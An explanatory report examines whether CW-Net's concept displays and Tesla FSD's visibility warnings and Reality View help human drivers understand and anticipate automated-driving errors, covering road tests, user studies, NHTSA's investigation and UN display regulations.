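CW-Net usually named the situation correctly, but in the driving simulation about two-thirds of the effect came from concepts that did not apply. In the aircraft simulation, the share was about half. One would expect these shares if every concept had the same influence whether or not it applied, since one of three concepts applies in the driving simulation and two of four in the aircraft one. A person reading the display would usually have seen the bend described correctly but would have had a poor account of why the car steered as it did.

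The revised method, CCW-Net, represents an absent concept as close to zero and uses a final layer in which a zero contributes nothing. It also adds training penalties when absent concepts affect the output. In the driving simulation, the new design achieved 87.5% even without those penalties. However, CCW-Net's average squared error in reproducing the expert's controls was about 28 times CW-Net's, although both could complete the task. In the aircraft simulation, the two methods had almost the same error.

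The quality of the labels mattered more than their number. In another aircraft test, labelling only 10% of the data barely changed CCW-Net's share, but introducing errors into 10% of the labels cut it from 97.3% to 71.6%. Concept accuracy hardly changed, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

These results do not transfer directly to Motional's car, whose concepts may have done better or worse. The networks in the simulations used only a few concepts and produced control commands, whereas the car's planner scored candidate trajectories. But Rountree and colleagues used CW-Net's own architecture, and their results are good evidence that sending a decision through named concepts does not ensure that the active concepts caused it. The guarantee Kenny described covers the full set of scores, but a supervisor will naturally look at the one or two highest.

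### The rest of the car

Even a faithful account of the planner's choice doesn't cover what happens before or after it. Like a confidence gauge, CW-Net depends on perception, so its concepts may look normal when the car has missed a pedestrian. And if the trajectory generator produces no path that avoids an obstacle, the concepts can explain why the planner chose one bad path over another, but not why no good path was available.

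CW-Net also cannot explain why a concept is active. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can attribute a stop to a resemblance to training scenes with stopped vehicles, but cannot identify what in the current scene caused the resemblance. An earlier method from the same line of research, the Prototype-Wrapper Network, compared a situation with specific recorded examples, which a person could inspect. Kenny and colleagues replaced these examples with general categories, which they considered more robust, and suggested combining the two.

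Rule-based safety software can override the planner's choice. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it", but this is true only when the planner chose to brake. In the road tests with a cyclist, the safety software stopped the car while the planner was choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist. The low cyclist score accurately described the planner, but a supervisor who thought it described the whole car would have had no explanation for the stop.

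## What CW-Net taught a safety driver and online participants

Motional installed CW-Net in one of its robotaxis and had a safety driver supervise the car with the concept percentages displayed. The driver at first misunderstood why the car behaved as it did in some situations, and the percentages pointed to a better explanation. In most of the simulator experiments, researchers scripted both the failure and the display, but in the road tests a real planner made the mistakes and the percentages came from its own computations. Because the road tests are only a handful of case studies, the CW-Net researchers also ran online studies with more people.

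### The car, the crew and the course

The car ran Motional's experimental planner, which had what Tomov calls "notable gaps". These made it a useful subject because its surprising behavior gave the display something to explain. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel. A dashboard showed the car's planned path and the concept percentages as they changed during the drive. To use it, the driver had to find the relevant concept, read the number and decide whether it fitted what was on the road.

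The car made its mistakes away from traffic. Kenny and colleagues place the surprising situations on a closed course or private lot, and MIT News mentions only a private track. Tomov writes of both a private track and public roads around Las Vegas. The team also recorded on public roads for an online study, but The Rundown reports that a person was driving the car at the time.

The closed course affected what the driver could learn. With no traffic behind it, the car could stop unnecessarily without causing a crash, and the team could send it past the same spot again. A supervisor on a public road would usually see a strange stop once and then have to drive on.

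### The traffic cone

The driver blamed the cone for the car's repeated stops, but the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" when no such vehicle was there. Removing the cone was a good test because the car should then have driven on if the driver was right and stopped again if the display was right. It stopped again. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's training data.

The check gave stronger evidence that the cone did not cause the stop than that the phantom vehicle did. Something else that stayed in place, such as a building or a map feature, might have led the planner to stop. A more direct test would leave the scene unchanged, lower the "approaching stopped vehicle" score inside the network, and see whether the planner still chose to stop. Rountree and colleagues used a similar method in their simulations and found that concepts often had a large influence even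 when they did not apply.

Even without the display, the driver would have stopped suspecting the cone after this check. The display added a reason to doubt that the cone was the cause and a better guess about what was. Tomov writes that the explanation helped the team understand and predict the stops and eventually resolve the problem, though he doesn't describe the fix.

### The cyclist

The cyclist case is more worrying because the car seemed to be driving well. It consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed it was responding to the cyclist. But the "close to cyclist" concept stayed below 1%. Once the driver noticed this, they became more careful around the cyclist.

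The researchers later traced the stops to the rule-based backup software, which braked when the planner's chosen path brought the car too close to the cyclist.

According to The Rundown's account of the *Nature* paper, the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to take in information about cyclists. The backup software could therefore brake for someone the planner had ignored. The two institutions' descriptions of this fault seem to conflict because they refer to different parts of the car. MIT News says the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", whereas Tomov says the car was "properly detecting" the cyclist.

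The driver could not have worked all this out from the percentage. A reading below 1% might also mean that CW-Net had failed to name a cyclist whom the planner was taking into account in some other way, and the cyclist concept had done very badly in the preprint's accuracy tests. Suppose that the driver initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the planner ignores cyclists. Suppose also that the reading always stays low if it does, and stays low 30% of the time if it doesn't. After seeing a low reading, the driver should raise the 10% to:

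0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 27%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the driver was right to be careful and why the researchers still had to investigate. A 27% chance that the planner is ignoring a cyclist is an excellent reason to slow down, since slowing down has almost no downside, but it is too low to conclude that the planner has this fault.

The driver's mental model improved in this case, but it is less clear that their predictions did. The car would stop for the cyclist on the next approach, and the driver would predict this whether they believed the planner or the backup software was responsible. The two beliefs lead to different predictions in situations that the tests did not include, such as when a cyclist swerves into the car's path too late for the backup braking to work. The better belief is still useful because a driver who holds it knows that only one layer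 of software is protecting the cyclist.

### The parked vehicles

The car also stopped unexpectedly near some parked vehicles, and again the driver's first explanation was wrong. This case is the weakest of the three as evidence for CW-Net's main advantage, because here the concept classifier ran alongside the planner and its scores did not affect the decision to stop.

Such a reading can still be useful, just as a falling barometer helps people predict rain without causing it. A concept that rises whenever the car is about to stop could help a driver expect the next stop. It is less useful to an engineer, who might fix whatever was raising the concept and find that the car still stopped.

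Parked vehicles also make a reading harder to check against the road. A high percentage for "approaching stopped vehicle" is plainly wrong on an empty road, but next to a row of parked vehicles it could be accurate, and the mistake would be stopping for vehicles that weren't in the way. The driver would then have to judge the decision to stop as well as the reading, and the display doesn't help with that.

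### Whether the driver acted any sooner

The tests involved very few drivers. Kenny and colleagues refer to "an experienced safety driver" and also report interviews with four safety drivers. Interviews are a good way to learn how professionals read the display and what annoys them about it, but interviewing four drivers is not the same as testing each situation with four drivers. A different driver might have looked at the dashboard less often, or might have suspected the backup braking from the way the car stopped.

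CW-Net produced its percentages in real time, so they were on the screen before the car stopped. But in the cone and cyclist cases, the driver watched the car stop and settled on a reason before the reading changed their mind. The display helped the driver correct their explanation of the first mistake rather than anticipate it, and they could then use the correction on the next approach.

Nobody has shown that the driver intervened sooner. MIT News says that a driver who knew about the cyclist problem "could" slow down or take manual control earlier in similar situations, and Tomov reports that the driver became more cautious. Neither gives a time or distance, and the preprint reports no intervention times. The researchers could have measured this on the same closed course by having several drivers approach a dummy cyclist, some with the display and some without, and recording how far away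 each one braked. They would also have needed approaches where the planner behaved correctly, to see whether the display led drivers to brake unnecessarily.

### Would other people have made the same mistake?

The preprint's online study tested whether CW-Net's explanations would change the minds of people who had not been in the car. Kenny and colleagues asked 120 people how far they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken belief in the three situations above, omitting a fourth. Average agreement was 5.46 without the explanations and 3.37 with them.

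The difference of 2.09 points is very large. It is 1.58 times the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary from person to person. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rating made with an explanation would show less agreement than one made without it about 87% of the time.

Without the explanations, people tended to share the driver's mistaken beliefs. The driver's errors were therefore not just one person's quirks, which makes the road tests more credible in that respect. The result also suggests that people with no training can connect a concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" with the car's behaviour.

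But the task was easy compared with supervising a car. The researchers had picked out the moment that mattered and put the mistaken belief into words. Participants only had to notice that the explanation didn't support it. Some of the fall in agreement might come from seeing a rival explanation, whether or not it was true.

A group that saw false concepts could have tested this. If people's agreement with the driver fell just as much when the display gave a wrong reason, the study would show that they believe what they read, not that they can tell when the car is wrong. Kaufman's participants gave lower ratings to false explanations that they could check against the road, but people can't check a planner's reasons that way because they can't see them.

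### Predicting what the car will do

The *Nature* paper also measures prediction. The Rundown describes two online studies from it. In one, nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts tried to anticipate the car's behaviour. The other compared the situation awareness of people who saw concept explanations with that of people who saw information about the car's speed and steering. After attention checks, the researchers analysed the answers of 99 people.

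MIT News says that the scenes came from real driving in Las Vegas and that the explanations "significantly improved" people's ability to predict what the car would do. In the 99-person study, the explanations also improved predictions of surprising events. Both studies were smaller than the preprint's, but their question was more useful, because a supervisor needs to know what the car is about to do more than whether a colleague's theory is right.

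The comparison with speed and steering is sensible. If the other group had seen no information, the concepts might have helped merely by giving people something to think about. But the comparison is not demanding, because speed and steering describe what the car is already doing, and a person in the driver's seat can feel both. Comparing the concepts with the planned path would be a much tougher test. The path shows the next few seconds directly, and the audit by Advani and colleagues found that a monitor using the plan and the car's motion predicted failures about as well as one using the planner's deeper layers. If people who could see the path predicted just as well without the concepts, the dashboard would need far fewer numbers.

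A participant who expected the car to brake suddenly in every clip would also do well on surprising events. However, the researchers also reported that participants' predictions improved more generally, which counts against this explanation.

Another weakness of the public-road recordings, but not of the closed-course tests, is that a person was driving, so CW-Net's concepts cannot have caused the car's movements. If participants were predicting what that person did next, a correct answer shows that the concepts describe traffic situations well, but not that they reveal why a planner acts as it does. If participants were predicting what the planner would have done in the same scene, the task was closer to supervision, but the answer came from a planner that was not controlling the car. Colley's videos of planned paths had much the same problem.

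The study with experts is too small to settle whether experience changes the benefit. With nine people in one group and 30 in the other, it could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. Kunze found that separate uncertainty readings helped less experienced drivers most, and a company deciding whether to give CW-Net's display to its safety drivers would want to know whether the same is true of this display. The nine experts also worked for the company that built the car, so they may already have known how the planner tends to behave, which would leave them less to learn from the display.

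Neither study tested whether a supervisor would look at the dashboard unprompted.

### The limits the researchers acknowledge

According to The Rundown, the project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept that the researchers tested in a limited number of scenarios and with one type of planner. It also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a production display must avoid distracting them.

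Percentages take time to interpret, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who has to act quickly. A reading of 60% for "close to another vehicle" might be normal in city traffic but alarming on an empty road, and a driver learns the difference only by watching the display for some time. If a driver takes 2 seconds to find a concept and make sense of it, a car going 50 km/h travels 28 metres before the driver begins to respond.

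Hiding the numbers and highlighting a concept only when it passed a threshold would save the driver some of this work, but it would not have helped in the cyclist case, where the informative reading stayed low. To highlight that reading, the car would have to compare the planner's concepts with its own perception and warn the driver when they did not match. This was possible in principle, since the perception software had detected the cyclist. But software that can detect such a mismatch could also brake or alert an engineer, which is Bainbridge's old objection to giving the job to a person.

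MIT News says that future versions could cover more concepts. That would help when the current list has no name for what the planner is reacting to, but it would also give the driver more to read, which could make the explanations harder to use at the wheel.

Most of what is known about these tests comes from the organisations that ran them. The Rundown, which did not take part, says the practical benefit is that safety drivers and engineers get a way to spot mismatches between what a car does and why it does it. It adds that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes, and that an important next step is to show that the insight comes early enough for people to intervene reliably.

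### An engineer has time that a driver lacks

The same display can be valuable to a test team and nearly useless in an emergency, because the two need it to work at very different rates. Suppose that a planner ignores cyclists, and that a safety driver has only a 5% chance of noticing the suspicious reading on any one encounter. If a fleet of test cars meets 100 cyclists, the chance that at least one driver notices is:

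1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

The team would almost certainly discover the fault if each driver's chance of catching it is independent of the others'. It could then change the planner, or tell every driver not to rely on the planner near cyclists. But if the backup braking is about to fail and a driver has to catch the fault in that one encounter, the driver would miss it 95% of the time.

All three situations suited the first kind of use. The car made the same mistake on each approach, so the driver and researchers could watch it again and form a new theory. With the cone, they could also test the theory by changing the scene. Engineers can also pause a recording and look at the scores for the paths the planner rejected, which a driver never sees. MIT News quotes Kenny as saying that real-time data "lets you test the system during deployment", and that a tester could pass the data to an engineer.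 Shah also points to its use in engineering and development.

CW-Net could still help a driver in the moment if the mistake develops slowly or the driver has seen it before. A driver who knows that the car brakes for phantom vehicles can glance at the dashboard on a quiet stretch of road, see the reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" start to rise, and be ready to press the accelerator before the car slows with a truck behind it. Confirming a mistake the driver half expects takes less thought than working out an unfamiliar reading.

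A driver meeting the cyclist fault for the first time has no such head start. They would see a cyclist ahead and a car that was not slowing down, which is reason enough to brake. Looking down to check whether the planner had taken the cyclist into account would only use up time they needed for braking.

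## Tesla's low-visibility warnings and the rules on telling the driver

Only a handful of trained people have used CW-Net, but ordinary drivers supervise Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system in about 3.2 million American cars. FSD should warn them when its cameras can't see well enough to drive, a part of its internal state that they can't easily judge for themselves. Since October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which that warning may have failed.

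### What the warning is for

FSD relies entirely on cameras to sense the road. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added a "degradation detection system" to its cars through a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The system is meant to detect when glare, fog or airborne dust is impairing the cameras and alert the driver in time to respond.

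A driver who has lowered the sun visor may see the road well while the camera's image is washed out. A driver can also see fog but doesn't know how thick it must be before the software starts losing track of vehicles. In a letter to Tesla dated July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

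In the letter, NHTSA also names two versions of the function, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and asks for their training data, classification thresholds, and counts of right and wrong detections. These requests suggest that both are trained classifiers that score the scene for poor visibility and respond when the score passes a threshold. NHTSA also asks what confidence value triggers each alert. Tesla's cars therefore seem to calculate something like the reading on Helldin's seven bars, but show the driver only an alert when the value is high enough.

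The classifier probably judges visibility from the same cameras that FSD drives with. If so, the same fault can make both fail. A bank of pale dust might look like empty, pale road, so that FSD detects nothing to avoid and the classifier does not register the poor visibility. A radar could expose the mistake by detecting a vehicle that the cameras had missed.

### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

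On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, covering an estimated 2,410,002 cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog, dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

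On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and planned to analyse six recent incidents that might be related. The number of cars under investigation rose to 3,203,754, largely because the agency added the 2025 and 2026 models, so the increase doesn't mean the problem had spread.

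NHTSA also shifted the focus of its investigation to whether the car warned its driver when it couldn't cope with poor visibility. In 2024 it described the problem as a failure of FSD's engineering controls to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In 2026 it described the problem as a failure to detect that the system was degraded and to warn the driver.

The July letter made 24 requests, with answers due by August 12, and still called the defect "alleged". Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* said the investigation was continuing as of October 20. It also reported that a Tesla had hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, a week earlier, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active, or established that poor camera visibility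 played any part.

### A missed hazard, a missing warning and a late one

In some of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system allegedly never detected that visibility was poor, and so gave no warning. Drivers who have seen the warning work before may take its absence to mean that visibility is good enough for the cameras, just as they may be misled by a confidence gauge that stays full.

In other crashes, the system alerted the driver only just before the crash. A driver at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² travels 47 metres before braking and another 61 metres while stopping. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver needs the alert about 3.5 seconds before the car would reach it at that speed, or 4.5 seconds if surprise adds a second to the response.

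NHTSA has asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, to alert the driver, and to disengage after the alert. These figures would show how much each step adds to the delay. If fog comes into view 8 seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle, and the software takes 4 seconds to recognise it and 1 more to issue the alert, the driver gets 3 seconds, half a second too few. A clearer message on the screen wouldn't shorten the 5 seconds before the alert.

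The remaining fault concerns how FSD drives. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency describes these crashes in its summary closing the preliminary stage, which has the same title and date as the one opening the engineering analysis.

Glare or dust could cause all of these faults at once, but fixing one would not necessarily fix the others. A timely visibility warning gives the driver a chance to brake for a vehicle that FSD still can't detect. Better image processing might let FSD detect the vehicle, and then the driver would not need a warning. If FSD loses track of a vehicle in clear air, a correctly working visibility warning should not appear.

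### A quieter alert

A driver also has to notice the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether anyone studied how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

There could be a good reason to avoid a loud red alert. If most alerts were false, as is likely when real failures are rare, drivers would learn to ignore it. NHTSA separately asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused, and whether these changes made the system miss more real cases.

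But a silent yellow message is a poor choice for an urgent problem, because the drivers who need it most have stopped looking at the screen and won't see it. Participants in the MEDIATOR project's online simulation expected a sound when the automation became less reliable. Sounding a chime only for the most dependable alerts might reduce the annoyance without leaving drivers to find the message by chance, but only if the software could identify which alerts were dependable.

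### Tesla's position

Tesla says FSD requires drivers to pay attention to the road and intervene when necessary, according to Reuters reporting cited in FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. This accurately describes a Level 2 driver's job, but it doesn't settle whether the warning is adequate, because Tesla installed the degradation detection system to help drivers recognise when to intervene.

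Tesla also told NHTSA that its updated detection system "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it at the time. The effect could have been as small as a slightly earlier alert, and even if the update had prevented all three crashes, six would remain.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described another improvement, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminated the degradation caused by glare. If that is true, it would be better than a warning because the cameras would keep working. But eliminating glare would not by itself help with fog or dust. In its July letter, NHTSA asked which cars had the feature, how Tesla had tested it, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

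The letter also lists 15 public statements and asks whether they match what FSD can do. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Another Tesla post claimed that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who believes these statements will not see fog as a reason to take over, and may discount a yellow message that suggests otherwise. On Victor's test track, some drivers still expected the car to act after being told its limits, and statements like Musk's would make that expectation harder to correct.

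### What remains unproven

NHTSA has not shown that a better warning would have prevented any of the nine crashes. To do so, it would have to establish when the software could have detected the poor visibility, whether the driver was watching, and whether the driver could see the hazard. It also counts crashes in which FSD was engaged at any point in the last 15 seconds, so a driver may have taken over before the impact.

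The crashes can't show how often the warning fails, because nine failures could come from a system that misses nine of every ten dangerous episodes or nine of every ten thousand. The counts of correct, missed and false detections that NHTSA requested would help distinguish these possibilities, if Tesla's test data represent the roads where people drive. NHTSA has also asked for the miles driven each month with and without FSD, which it would need to estimate a crash rate.

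The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla gave NHTSA a potentially important document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, a Romanian report, notes that the document's contents are not public and that its title might be literal, ironic or about a narrow technical case. The title is therefore not evidence that Tesla regretted removing radar.

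### What the ordinary screen shows

Besides visibility alerts, Tesla's screens have long shown drivers the road and traffic around the car. Until recently, they drew these in simple graphics, which The News International's *Tesla rolls out FSD v15 with 'GTA-style' photorealistic Reality View* (2026) calls "abstract wireframe graphics". As with the boxes in the Guangzhou simulator, a truck missing from the drawing could show the driver that FSD had not detected it.

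On November 21, 2026, Tesla began sending FSD v15 to early-access users. The new version has a display called Reality View, which shows the car from above and behind in a realistic moving scene. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the display shows where FSD intends to turn or park, and that a floating arrow marks which roundabout exit the car will take. The arrow could help a driver notice early that the car is going to take the wrong exit.

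Reality View is a weaker guide to what FSD has detected. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), it replaces "all of the explicit model signals" with a single generated picture. Musk called it "real-time AI video generation" in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). A generative model produces a plausible scene, which can differ from the one the planner used. It might fill a foggy lane with clear, empty road, or draw a truck that the planner had ignored, which would lead the driver to believe wrongly that the car was accounting for the truck.

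The picture may still be partly faithful. Musk's comments suggest that Tesla generates it from features of the system that processes the camera images, so a vehicle missing from those features might well be missing from the screen too. But the driver needs to know whether the planner used the same information, and a realistic picture doesn't show that.

Reality View also makes mistakes that may be unrelated to the driving. Teslarati's reviewer found the scenery impressive but noticed that it shifted as the car moved and that the road signs showed it was generated. Drivers who get used to garbled signs will have less reason to worry when something else on the screen looks wrong. The reviewer also noticed a lag, which Musk attributed to limited computing power. At 100 km/h, every tenth of a second of lag puts the picture 2.8 metres behind the car.

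An obvious risk is that people will watch the screen for its own sake, as the headline *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* (DaSilva, 2026) suggests. The display can fill the whole screen. The same update makes driver monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles, and the release notes list no change to the visibility alert.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether either display helps Tesla drivers anticipate errors. NHTSA's investigation may provide some evidence, because the agency has asked Tesla to recreate what the screen would have shown just before and during each crash, along with the planned path. If a vehicle was visible through the windscreen but missing from the screen, the driver had a clue and either didn't notice the discrepancy or didn't act on it. If dust blocked the view of both the cameras and the driver, the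 screen could not have helped. But studying only crashes won't show how often drivers noticed a missing vehicle and braked in time.

### What Level 3 cars must tell the driver

The United States doesn't apply the United Nations vehicle regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own cars, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. Many other countries require an authority to approve a system before it goes on sale, and the UN regulations specify what information the system must give the driver.

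UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 automated lane keeping. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 an amendment has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes. The car must show clearly whether the system is active and report any failure affecting its operation. It must also detect every situation in which it needs to hand back control and issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

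The request must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and it must become more insistent within 4 seconds. The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, though it can begin immediately if there is a severe failure.

The regulation requires manufacturers to have a strategy for detecting conditions such as fog that shorten the sensors' range, and for compensating for them, for instance by having the system slow the car, return control to the driver or stay off. An alert immediately before a crash would not satisfy these rules if the system could have detected the fog earlier.

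### What driver assistance must tell the driver

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance systems such as FSD. The system must show whether it is active and tell the driver when it detects a failure or detects that it has passed one of its limits. It must also monitor the driver's attention and, if warnings don't work, tell the driver to take back control immediately. The driver doesn't get the 10 seconds given at Level 3, because they should already be watching. The regulation forbids manufacturers from misleading customers about what the system can do.

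| | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Regulation 171 (driver assistance) |
|---|---|---|
| Show whether the system is active | Yes | Yes |
| Report detected failures | Yes | Yes |
| Time to respond before the car acts on its own | Normally at least 10 seconds | No equivalent; the driver must be ready at all times |
| Show a confidence level | No | No |
| Maximum rate of missed or false warnings | None | None |

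Neither regulation requires the car to display how confident it is or sets a numerical standard for the accuracy of its warnings. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety case and tests the car, so it could reject a plainly useless warning system. But the manufacturer doesn't have to show, for example, that its car recognises 95% of dangerous fog with no more than one false alarm a month.

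This matters more at Level 2, because requiring the system to report a limit once it detects one doesn't help the driver when detection fails, as NHTSA alleges happened with Tesla's system. A useful standard would have to cap both missed and false warnings, because a car could meet a cap on missed warnings alone by sounding the alarm constantly, or a cap on false ones alone by never sounding it.

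### A picture of the road, or only the plan

The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Tesla'nın sevilen özelliğine yasak geliyor* describes a draft amendment to Regulation 171 from early 2026 that would have required cars to show continuously how they perceived the traffic, lanes and obstacles around them. Some national representatives feared that a detailed moving picture would draw drivers' eyes from the road. According to Sözcü, the text that negotiators agreed in January and the UN adopted in June treats a display of the planned manoeuvre as sufficient and restricts more elaborate pictures.

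Their fear of distraction was reasonable, since Kunze's drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at a simple heartbeat display. But the compromise has a drawback, because in Guangzhou the boxes around detected objects seemed to improve drivers' awareness more than the planned path did. A rule that treated head-up displays and central touchscreens differently might keep some of that benefit with less distraction.

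Reality View may run into these restrictions in Europe. Sözcü reports that the Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved a separate European version of Tesla's software in April 2026 and must assess every major update. A 2008 European Commission recommendation advises limiting moving images unrelated to safety. No authority had formally decided to ban the display when Sözcü published its report in late November.
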